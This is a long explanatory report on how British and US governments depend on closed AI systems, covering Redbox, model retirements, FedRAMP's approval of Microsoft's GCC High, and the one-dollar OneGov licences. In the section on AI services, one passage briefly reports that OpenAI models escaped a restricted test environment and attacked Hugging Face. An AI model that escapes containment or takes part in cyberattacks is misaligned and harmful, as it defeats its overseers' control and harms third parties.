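# Government dependence on closed AI systems: procurement, computing power and oversight

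## What a state buys when it buys closed AI

Governments in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe now rely on privately owned artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, answer questions from the public and support military operations. The newest tools use large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. Many are closed AI systems, meaning that the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds), training data and code to itself, and customers can only use the finished system. In this report, "provider" means the company that controls the model, the cloud or the platform, even where the state pays a reseller or contractor instead.

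States depended on private suppliers long before AI, for products such as payroll software and fighter aircraft. A closed model differs from most earlier purchases because the buyer cannot predict its behaviour from a specification, the provider replaces it every year or two, and it usually runs on a private company's machines. Public bodies often have good reasons to buy these systems. The dispute is over what they can still check and change afterwards.

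### One query, four layers

In 2024 Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) set up Redbox, a tool that let officials question a language model about documents they uploaded. In a public record released in October 2025, DBT reported that about 200 people were in the trial that February, with around 50 active each day. The department had cleared Redbox for information marked Official-Sensitive, so the documents could include trade negotiation strategy.

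When an official uploaded papers and asked a question, Redbox split the papers into passages, and an Amazon model called Titan turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Redbox then looked for passages whose vectors were close to the question's. DBT's team set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.65, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Redbox sent the matching passages and the question to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Claude wrote the answer, and the official was responsible for checking it against the sources.

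Amazon controlled the data centres where this work ran. It chooses the chips, decides when to replace them and sets how much capacity each region gets. The customer picks a region and sees little beyond its name (DBT does not give the one it used). On Microsoft's rival cloud, Azure, a customer can keep processing in a single region or within an EU or US zone, but according to Microsoft's *Deployment types*, the "global" option, which lets any Azure region process a query, gets new models first. In its separate cloud for the US government, Microsoft offers only a government zone or a single region. A state unhappy with one company's data centres has few alternatives. Eyre, in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, counted three dominant cloud companies in early 2024 (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and put Nvidia's share of the market for designing the chips at 80 to 95 per cent.

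The cloud service is the layer above the data centre. In this case it was Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many companies. DBT ran its own Bedrock account, where it decided who could log in, and kept a copy of every exchange in a store that only authorised staff could open. But it could not look into the accounts where the model ran. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each model into accounts that Amazon staff operate and the model's developer cannot enter, so Anthropic would never see an official's question. Customers have little means of checking this, and it does not hold for every model. AWS's *Data retention* lists a setting under which Amazon may keep customers' data and share it with the developer, and some models are open only to customers who accept that setting.

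Anthropic owns the model, and only Anthropic can retrain it. DBT had black-box access, meaning that it could send inputs and see outputs but could not inspect the model itself. It cited Anthropic's own model card, the document in which a developer reports its test results, as evidence of the model's quality. The card lists scores of 79 per cent on a general reasoning test, 92.3 per cent on school arithmetic, and between 40.5 and 55.1 per cent on harder mathematics. None of those scores concerns trade papers. When asked for the model's architecture, the department answered "generative pre-trained transformers" and linked to Anthropic's announcement of a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its team did test its own retrieval step intensively, tracked users' complaints on a dashboard, and planned to adopt an evaluation framework from Britain's AI Security Institute.

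Only the top layer, the application, was the department's own. DBT published the code, and contractors made up less than half of the development team. It could rewrite the instructions to the model, move the 0.65 threshold or swap Claude for something else. This control proved useful in December 2025, when the Incubator for AI, the central government team that wrote the original Redbox, retired its code. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that DBT carried on with its own version under a new name and had by then built tools such as a checker for submissions to ministers. The application, where the department was strongest, was also the quickest layer to build, and the first version took one month to get running, according to the same paper.

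### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

An application can be fully open source and still send every question to a closed model. Publishing the code of Redbox, for example, did not make Claude, a model it used, any more open.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run the model on their own machines. The developer may still keep the training data secret, so users cannot find out what the model learned from or whether that material included the questions in a published test. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. An outsider with enough computing power could repeat the training or trace an odd behaviour back to the texts behind it. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few examples.

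DBT has also tried open-weight models. Its *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025) describes work to run models such as Llama or Mistral inside the department's data platform, cut off from the public internet. This let the department choose which version of a model to use, but the platform ran on Amazon's SageMaker service, so the department still relied on Amazon's cloud and data centres. Australia's government has a similar arrangement. An agency that signs up for GovAI Hosting, a state-run service for building AI applications, receives a Microsoft Azure subscription or an AWS account.

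The difference between closed and open weights is clearest when a model is retired. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch, gives customers at least 60 days' notice and grants no extensions. Until then, it does not change a released version's weights. At retirement, it automatically moves many customers to a successor. When two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers could refuse the upgrade, but their applications then stopped working that day. In the US government cloud, Microsoft instead moved users of one GPT-4o version to GPT-4.1 wherever it had a matching offering. Agencies there usually get about 30 days to try a replacement inside their own cloud, compared with roughly 90 for commercial customers on the global service. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model faster if it finds a security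 or compliance problem.

Amazon does not move customers to a newer model when it retires an old one. Requests to the retired model fail unless the customer has a private agreement with the developer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 21 July 2025 as the date Claude 3 Sonnet was retired on Anthropic's own platform, nearly three months before DBT published the record that names it. Amazon kept the model longer. For London, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 10 October 2026 as the start of the model's "legacy" stage and 13 November as its retirement date. These dates are 34 days apart, although Amazon promises at least six months between the two. Amazon also warns customers to expect higher prices, set by the developer, towards the end. DBT may well have moved to a newer model by then. Retesting every prompt and threshold that staff had tuned to the old model is a larger job than changing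 the model's name in the code.

AWS's *Model lifecycle* provides for six months' notice of retirement for models added to Bedrock from 7 September 2026, or 45 days for some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement terms even on Bedrock, so a government that contracts with Amazon can be bound by OpenAI's timetable. Customers who rent open-weight models can lose access too. Amazon plans to drop Llama 3 70B in London and elsewhere on 30 March 2027. A department that wants to keep that model can download it and run it somewhere else, which it cannot do with Claude.

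### How a state checks its suppliers

Procurement, the set of rules by which public bodies choose suppliers and sign contracts, is meant to begin with competition, so that officials can compare products and ask difficult questions before they sign. Governments often acquire AI without competitive bidding. The New Orleans police used predictive software from the data company Palantir for years without the city council's knowledge, because Palantir had donated it and a gift did not trigger the usual checks. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) recounts this case and reports interviews with nineteen employees of seven American cities, who described small purchases on government cards, free public tools, university partnerships and AI features that vendors added to existing contracts. The paper concludes that most guidance on buying AI responsibly is written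 for formal tenders and so misses most acquisitions. In Britain, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, representatives of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describe its dealings with AI vendors as "collaborations" rather than procurement.

Security approval can catch what competition misses. Around the start of 2026, Microsoft began to switch on Anthropic's models by default in its Copilot office assistant in some regions, but left them off by default in the EU and Britain. It could not offer them in its US government clouds because they lacked certification under FedRAMP, the federal scheme that decides whether a cloud service may handle government data. However, this approval concerns data protection and gives no assurance that a model's answers are right, and the reviewers work largely from documents that the supplier gives them.

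States could ask for more in their AI contracts, but few do. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77 per cent of the provisions as boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3 per cent, cybersecurity for 3.0 per cent, and fairness and accountability for 2.4 per cent. Counting clauses is a crude measure, since one well-drafted right of inspection can matter more than pages of boilerplate. But Kim and Kesari also find that agencies typically lack the staff to assess an algorithm's risks. Such an agency does not know which clauses to ask for, and some of these contracts run for a decade or more.

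Auditors who later review a government's use of AI need records of it. A freedom-of-information request in 2026 revealed that Britain's Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Without a central record, auditors have no list from which to draw a sample. Even a published record can mislead. DSIT answered "No" when asked whether any external supplier was involved in the central government's version of Redbox, which 2,000 civil servants were using in early 2025. This was presumably because its own staff had written the application, but the tool ran on Amazon's cloud and passed every question to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

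Legislatures can summon officials, withhold money and change the law. For military or intelligence uses, however, official secrecy limits what they learn to a few members, who seldom have technical staff. Courts can order disclosure, but only after someone brings a case. Privacy International points out that this is hard for a person who does not know that AI handled her file, or at which stage. If she does sue, the supplier can invoke trade secrecy, which legally protects information whose commercial value depends on its staying confidential.

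Freedom of information law lets anyone request government records, and the Ministry of Defence's admission shows that such requests still work. British and American law both exempt trade secrets and national security material. With closed AI, it matters just as much that a department can release only what it holds. The department never received Anthropic's weights, training data or internal test logs, so it cannot release them in response to a request.

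### Explanation, verification and power

Complaints about "black box" AI in government often confuse three separate things: explaining an output, citing its sources and publishing the code. Explaining an output means giving the reasons the model produced that answer rather than another. The references in DBT's tool show an official which passage an answer draws on, but not why the model stressed that passage and left out the next. Publishing the code would not be enough to explain an output either, since, as Privacy International observes, a person can see the code and still not understand a decision about her.

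Verification means checking a claim about the system against evidence that does not come from the provider alone. Examples of such claims are "Anthropic cannot read these prompts" and "the model scores 79 per cent on this test". Outsiders can verify the test score without knowing how the model works, but how much else they can check depends on whether they have black-box access or deeper access.

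Power over the provider is the ability to make it change the system, keep it running or stop. It does not follow from the other two. A department that could explain every answer and verify every claim would still lose Claude 3 Sonnet on the day Amazon had set. A department that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep that version for as long as it likes, but this does not help it understand the model's answers.

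### The case for buying

Officials who choose closed systems have a strong case, beginning with what the product can do. GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions about government services, uses an Anthropic model. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the model runs inside the government's own AWS account. daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of press coverage, reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent over two public pilots and that it withstood 508 adversarial attempts. Newer models and the work of the government's own data scientists both contributed to the improvement, though answers slowed to an average of 10.7 seconds. Still, a department that had built or frozen its own model would have had to make the improvement itself.

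The same service is evidence that a government can evaluate a closed model it buys. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a study in which the government team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, analysed how 641 people used the tool and asked 144 participants to compare answers at different speeds. The team did not need the model's weights for any of this. For a narrow service with a known set of correct answers, officials may learn more from testing the whole product than from inspecting its internals.

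Hosted closed models also have advantages in speed and cost. DBT had a working tool within a month. Its trial had about 50 users a day, so specialised chips bought for it would have sat idle most of the time, whereas a hosted model costs money only when somebody uses it. The provider also handles security maintenance. Microsoft patches the software around its hosted models without changing their outputs, while a department that hosts its own model needs staff to do this work indefinitely. Even forced retirement can be defended, since old models tend to be weaker and Anthropic presents its replacements as safer.

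Systems that governments build themselves are not especially open either. Privacy International applies its black-box complaint to AI that governments build as well as AI that they buy, and concedes that replacing outdated public technology has merit. DSIT reported that its own tool, Redbox, "passed testing by the i.AI team", but did not publish the criteria. It said the tool was meant to give access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". The Incubator for AI then retired Redbox, as any vendor might have. It is fairer to compare closed AI with existing government IT, which is old and badly documented in many places, than with an ideal public system that nobody has funded.

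This case is strongest for tools that a department could lose for a month without harm. It weakens as the state comes to rely on one provider for essential work. Eyre advises asking before any purchase whether existing staff could build the system, and whether the task needs AI at all.

### Government by API

James Goodwin and Arvind Salem raise the broadest objection in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, as Redbox did to Claude. They wrote the paper after Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Goodwin and Salem argue that decades of outsourcing replaced public-sector workers with private-sector ones, and that AI "effectively replaces both with privately developed systems".

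They see several consequences for accountability. An agency that hired private guards in Iraq bought a service with fairly definite limits, while an agency that buys AI buys general "intelligence" and will be tempted to delegate more to it each year. This drift is hard to stop because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation even when they know it may be wrong. As AI takes over more decisions, policy comes to depend on how somebody has configured the system. Agencies make those choices through procurement, where political appointees can dominate, rather than through legislation or notice-and-comment rulemaking, the American procedure in which an agency must publish a draft rule and answer the public's objections. Career civil servants, who run that procedure and can warn Congress of abuse, lose their role in making policy.

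Much of this applies even to Redbox, a mild case. The choice of Claude and the similarity threshold shaped what officials read, and the public learned of both more than six months after the trial's planned end. DBT, DSIT and the Ministry of Defence all name the individual user as the safeguard against error, but people who trust a machine too much are less likely to notice its mistakes. Goodwin and Salem are also right that dependence spreads out of sight. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products that federal agencies use, so a dispute with Anthropic also affects agencies that never signed a contract with it.

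The claim that AI replaces the people who do government work goes too far. Redbox gave civil servants and contractors more to do and displaced neither, and an official still answered for the final text. Goodwin and Salem introduce their example of a fully automated military operation with "in theory". They also count code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as part of the government's entanglement because nobody can identify it afterwards. Such code raises questions about origin and quality, but it creates little dependence because it keeps running if Anthropic withdraws. Procurement is also subject to democratic control. Goodwin and Salem themselves propose that Congress restrict what the military may buy, as it did with certain Chinese companies in section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, and that agencies write the detailed rules in public. The problem is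 that legislators have rarely used this power for AI.

In the long term, they propose that the civil service design and develop its own AI tools instead of using private foundation models. DBT's experience suggests that current practice is far from this. Its staff could write an application and even run an open-weight model, but they still rented the cloud and the data centre.

Whether a given government has kept control therefore depends on the particulars of each purchase, and four questions bring most of them out:

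1. What could the state inspect? A department may have seen the weights, the test records and the data centre, or only a sales document and the model's answers.
2. Who set the rules of use? They may come from a statute, from the contract or from the provider's usage policy, which the provider can usually rewrite.
3. What would leaving cost? The price of another licence is only the beginning of it, because staff must retrain and teams must rebuild and retest whatever they had fitted to the old system.
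4. Who outside the executive could find out? An auditor, a legislator, a judge or a journalist needs both a legal right to ask and a record that somebody has kept.

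## Microsoft's government cloud: approved after an incomplete inspection

On 26 December 2024 the US government approved Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive federal data, although its reviewers had worked through only two of the many services in the package. GCC High is a suite of office software that includes email and the Teams meeting tool. The dispute over it was about encryption and security records, not an AI model. The case matters for AI because the programme that approved GCC High also approves the clouds that AI services run on and, increasingly, the AI services themselves.

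The case is also unusually well documented. In March 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an account of it based on internal memos, emails, logs and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

### One approval for many agencies

In 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to move to the cloud where they could do so securely and at reasonable cost. It created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to check the products. Until then each agency had vetted every service for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the federal security requirements differently. Under FedRAMP the government reviews a service once and many agencies rely on the result. The programme is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, and it lists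 services on a public website, the Marketplace.

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law at the end of 2022. An agency must now presume that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP approval is adequate for its own use, though it must still issue its own authorisation before using the service. A 2024 White House memo lets an agency set aside the presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the file "wholly or substantially deficient". Few agencies have the staff to check the file for such deficiencies, so a gap in the central review tends to affect every agency that uses the service.

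Much of the checking happens before FedRAMP sees anything. A company seeking approval hires and pays a FedRAMP-accredited firm to test its product against federal standards. On the route Microsoft took, an agency that wanted the product then did its own review and authorised it, and FedRAMP looked at the file last. Many agencies took this route because FedRAMP was so slow. FedRAMP (2025) reported that by mid-2024 it had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years, and that more than 75 services agencies had already authorised were waiting for it.

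FedRAMP knew that assessors might hesitate to criticise the clients who pay them. According to ProPublica, it encouraged them to tell its reviewers in confidence anything they would not put in an official report. The GSA did not answer questions about this back channel. It said the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors who find a problem should record it formally so the provider can fix it.

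### The missing diagrams

The Justice Department was the first to adopt GCC High. Some of its officials worried about who might see court and law enforcement records in a private cloud, and department rules barred anyone but US citizens from helping to maintain its systems without a waiver. Its IT specialists believed GCC High could meet these needs. After an assessment firm and the department had each evaluated the product, Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, authorised it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The Marketplace then listed GCC High as "in process", which helped Microsoft sell it elsewhere.

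The file reached FedRAMP that April. At about the same time, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had approved many incomplete files. FedRAMP's staff began reviewing files more closely and soon noticed that GCC High's had no data flow diagrams.

A data flow diagram shows each server or service that handles a piece of data, the connections between them, and how the system protects the data on each connection. Encryption in transit usually covers one connection at a time. An email might leave an official's laptop encrypted, reach a server that decrypts it to scan for viruses, and then travel to a second server for storage. If the system does not encrypt the email again before sending it to the second server, an intruder inside the network can read it, although the company can still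 truthfully say that it encrypts email. Without a complete diagram, a reviewer can test only the connections she knows about, so she cannot confirm that encryption covers the whole route.

FedRAMP asked for such diagrams for every service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too difficult, and the reviewers agreed to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy, but it left out where data is encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the detail it expected, but Microsoft's diagrams never included that much detail. "We never got past Exchange," one former reviewer told ProPublica. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this material.

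Microsoft blames the request. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, called it a "rock fetching exercise" and said something was always missing "because there was no standard". A company spokesperson said that providers had to guess how abstract the drawings should be, and that Microsoft found other ways to share the information. The complaint has some force, since a supplier cannot reliably meet an unwritten requirement. But it does not explain why Amazon and Google were able to meet the request, or why the template did not help Microsoft. ProPublica's sources suggest that Microsoft had trouble because it had built the service on decades-old code and its own engineers struggled to map it. Microsoft accepts that its products are complex but says they meet federal requirements.

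The evidence about the assessors is weaker. A former reviewer says that in 2020 two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed for a sufficient assessment. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos, which recommended the product, "absolutely refutes" that it would approve something it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

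In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had approved, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. A White House security official then called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, who took the call as support for standing firm. That October, Conrad told Microsoft that the review was over and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted approval. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions but still lacked "visibility into the security gaps". The 480 hours equal about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over more than three years.

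### Approved because agencies already used it

Conrad's decision did not last. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. He later told ProPublica that FedRAMP decides who may act as an assessor, so it should have raised any doubts about the work with Kratos. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, also criticised FedRAMP's approach at the meeting. Microsoft says she still maintains that FedRAMP improperly dismissed an extensive evaluation by her staff.

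Meanwhile, GCC High had spread. Other agencies took the Justice Department's authorisation as a sign that the product met federal standards. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High to companies such as Boeing as meeting them. Some contractors now feared they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

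Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. His new team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine evidence from Microsoft, which should have resolved the complaint about drawing standards. The team got through two services, Exchange Online and Teams. A summary of its findings lists "fundamental" problems, including how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities and how it scanned for them. It also records a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him. Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it this feedback.

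According to the same summary, the team approved the product anyway because refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H" and approval with conditions for continued oversight was a "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to study the file carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

The rules made it likely that widespread use would substitute for evidence, even if everyone acted in good faith. Agencies could deploy GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, so each year of delay added users who would be harmed by a refusal. In 2020 a refusal would have disrupted one department, but by late 2024 it would have disrupted several, along with part of the defence industry. Microsoft could sell the product throughout the review and had little to lose by answering slowly, while refusal,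 FedRAMP's main sanction, became harder to use. The Justice Department also had reason to press for approval, because its officials would be blamed for any serious breach if FedRAMP had not approved the product.

Low introductory prices can speed up this dependence. ProPublica reported in April 2026 that Microsoft gave federal customers a "free" security upgrade in the early 2020s, which left them facing a costly switch or higher subscription fees when the trial ended. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request for better security. AI companies have since offered agencies licences for a dollar or less.

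The approval has a reasonable defence. If FedRAMP had refused, agencies with their own authorisations might well have kept using GCC High, and FedRAMP would have had no conditions to enforce. The Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres. An incomplete inspection does not prove that a system is unsafe, and ProPublica does not report a breach of GCC High itself.

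Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft corporate vice president, dismisses "recent flawed reporting" in the March company blog post *Built on Trust* and describes a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" that ended in full authorisation. Lorimer treats the unresolved items as routine and says Microsoft is handling them under a standard remediation plan. Such plans are common, but the review examined only two of many services, so it was not exhaustive. The post also does not address FedRAMP's written finding that its team lacked confidence in the system. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because the full security file goes to agencies' chief information officers and not to the public.

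### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that for a decade Microsoft had used engineers abroad, some of them in China, to maintain Defense Department systems. Staff in the United States, called "digital escorts", supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. Microsoft used a similar arrangement in GCC High and in GCC, which served parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they used no support staff in China for federal customers, and Google said its staff met the government's location and citizenship requirements.

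A Justice Department employee said officials there learned of the practice from ProPublica, not from Microsoft or FedRAMP, despite the department's citizenship rule. Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Both accounts may be true, since information given to a few officials can be lost when they change jobs. It also never reaches the other agencies that rely on the file. A data flow diagram would not have revealed the arrangement either, because it shows machines and not the people who maintain them.

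Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems within days of the first report and has since ended the practice across its government systems. The Pentagon sent it a formal letter of concern that August and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the programme was "designed to comply with contracting rules" but created unacceptable risk.

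### Officials who joined Microsoft

Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had started a Justice Department effort in 2021 to pursue contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Monaco left government in January 2025 and became the company's president of global affairs. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between Rogers's hiring and the decisions on GCC High. It says Monaco does not work on federal contracts or oversee the company's dealings with the government, and that both appointments complied with all ethics rules.

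ProPublica presents no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced either of them, and Rogers already had a reason to defend a system she had deployed. The moves still matter because the Justice Department is a major GCC High customer and would also prosecute a supplier for false security claims. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. There is no public sign of a similar case over GCC High.

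FedRAMP now recruits partly by offering the prospect of a later job in industry. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) advertises posts for engineers who, after two years, will "head to the private sector as an unparalleled expert" or stay in the civil service. This may be the only way to attract skilled people on government pay, but it also means some reviewers will examine companies they hope to work for.

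### A smaller FedRAMP with faster rules

FedRAMP, which must enforce the conditions on GCC High, has shrunk. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut the programme's staff and budget early on. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and $10 million a year, its lowest budget in a decade. FedRAMP resumed hiring that May, starting with four lead engineers, and planned to recruit more junior ones afterwards. The GSA put Waterman on leave on 31 July over remarks about the preference for veterans in federal hiring, then reinstated him in late August.

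Officials also describe FedRAMP's task more modestly than before. In 2024 the White House budget office's memo *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* said FedRAMP "must be an expert program" able to validate cloud companies' security claims. The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* says the programme is "not an oversight or enforcement body".

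That division of labour would work if agencies could ask suppliers for whatever they needed, but FedRAMP's 2026 rules for agencies restrict this. An agency may ask a certified provider to clarify its file, but it must not require further material unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The restriction spares companies from answering the same questions dozens of times, which was the programme's purpose from the start. But when the central review has been thin, the agency is responsible for a risk that it has only a limited right to investigate.

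The main reform is a new route to approval called 20x, which FedRAMP announced in March 2025 and opened for general use in the summer of 2026. The older process relied on long written descriptions of a company's defences. Under 20x, the company supplies measurable evidence, much of it automated and machine-readable, against a list of "Key Security Indicators". FedRAMP certifies the service directly, so the company no longer needs an agency to adopt it first. The programme now calls its approval "certification" instead of "authorisation", to avoid confusion with an agency's own decision. It has also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D, and added an entry level, Class A.

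Some of this addresses what went wrong with GCC High. Automated evidence is harder to replace with a vague white paper, and a provider that can win approval before it has federal customers cannot use those customers as an argument for approval. But the rules mostly specify the required results and leave the method open. *Time for a Change*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that providers will largely define and justify their own security methods. FedRAMP's small staff will still have to judge whether those justifications are good.

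The old incentive also survives in the time limit on Class A services, which agencies should not use for more than twelve months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class. An open application can therefore keep a lightly checked product in use, much as the "in process" listing did for GCC High. Outsiders would struggle to see this happening because, according to FedRAMP's 2026 changelog, the Marketplace stopped publishing figures in July 2026 on how widely agencies reuse each approval.

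### AI services on approved clouds

In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving AI products priority, and GSA (2025) said it had cut approval times to about five weeks. Some earlier reviews had taken almost two years. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to complete the full process at Class C, roughly the old moderate level. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certification at Class C, Google's Gemini for Government has one at Class B, and Anthropic has begun the process. No service has yet earned a 20x certification at Class D, the successor to the level at which FedRAMP approved GCC High.

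Agencies benefit from faster reviews, since many AI models would be replaced before a two-year review ended. FedRAMP says products with pilot certifications are already in wide use across government, but that it lacks the data to show this. If so, dependence on AI services is growing faster than the programme can measure it, and a later decision to withdraw a certification could face the objection that decided the GCC High case, that agencies already rely on the product.

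New models can also reach agencies inside a product that already has approval, although that approval never covered a model's behaviour. In August 2026 OpenAI made its new GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already approved. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Waterman responded that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not sell to the government, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

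AI products also rely on the approvals of the clouds they run on. Under the 2024 memo, when another company builds a service on an approved cloud, reviewers should presume that the cloud's assessment is adequate. If an AI company chose a cloud with gaps like those in GCC High, its federal customers would be exposed to the same gaps, and reviewers of the AI product would have little reason to look for them. Since 2 November 2026, the Marketplace has listed the outside services that each product relies on and marked which of them FedRAMP has certified. GCC High would be marked as certified, however, and an agency would have to open the file to find the warning.

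## AI for US civilian agencies: one-dollar licences and the terms that followed

In August 2025, GSA offered agencies a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1, and a year of Google's Gemini for $0.47, under an initiative called OneGov. It issued its standard contract terms for language models only in the autumn of 2026, when the first of these offers was about to run out.

### What a dollar bought

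Agencies used to buy the same commercial software separately, each negotiating with a reseller. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, argued that this weakened the government's bargaining position and left agencies with different terms for identical products. Under OneGov, GSA would negotiate once for all agencies. According to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), the $1 annual price covered a whole agency.

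Agencies took up the offers quickly. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA director, who said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. It is less clear how many of them used the tools. OpenAI counted over a million users, but its figure included state and local government.

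The one-dollar licences covered finished chat products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Government, but not programming access through an API. An agency that wanted to build its own tool on one of these models, as Britain's DBT did with Redbox, had to pay for that access separately. Google's offer was somewhat broader and included a 20 per cent discount on the list price of its cloud services, which also gave agencies a reason to move more of their data to Google.

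The offers also included few details about the second year. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, told Gemini customers they would have to renew at a per-user price. On its ChatGPT page, it said that subscriptions would not renew automatically and that prices would depend on the number of users. Its Claude page gave only the date access would end.

### Ask Sage's protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI to government, tried to stop the deals. On 15 August 2025, nine days after GSA announced the ChatGPT offer, the company filed a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also hears companies' complaints about federal contracts. Ask Sage argued that an unlimited licence for $1 broke with commercial practice, risked locking agencies in and would hinder later competition. It also said ChatGPT Enterprise did not meet federal security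 requirements. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that the company protested the Claude offer on similar grounds and then the Gemini offer.

GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests on 18 December without considering any of these arguments. Its decision in the OpenAI case, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), is based on how GSA arranged the sale. GSA had added ChatGPT to an existing contract with Carahsoft in June 2024, and it later created the one-dollar offer by revising that contract's price list rather than awarding a new contract. GAO reviews contract awards and generally treats later changes as administration, which it leaves to the agency.

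An exception covers changes that go beyond the scope of the original contract, since an agency could otherwise avoid competition by expanding an existing contract. But only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can invoke it. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft on the contract it was challenging, so GAO classed it as a supplier. GAO accepted that the change might hurt Ask Sage's sales but said the harm was too indirect.

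The decision follows established procurement law, but it left a gap in oversight. Rival AI suppliers had the most to lose from a one-dollar ChatGPT, and those that sold through a reseller could not bring a case. GAO took four months to decide that it would not hear the complaint, a third of the offer's twelve-month term. Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive, told Washington Technology in *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) that the deals guaranteed "the squandering of billions in taxpayer dollars". He was speaking for a competitor and gave no calculation, but no public body has ruled on whether the prices were proper.

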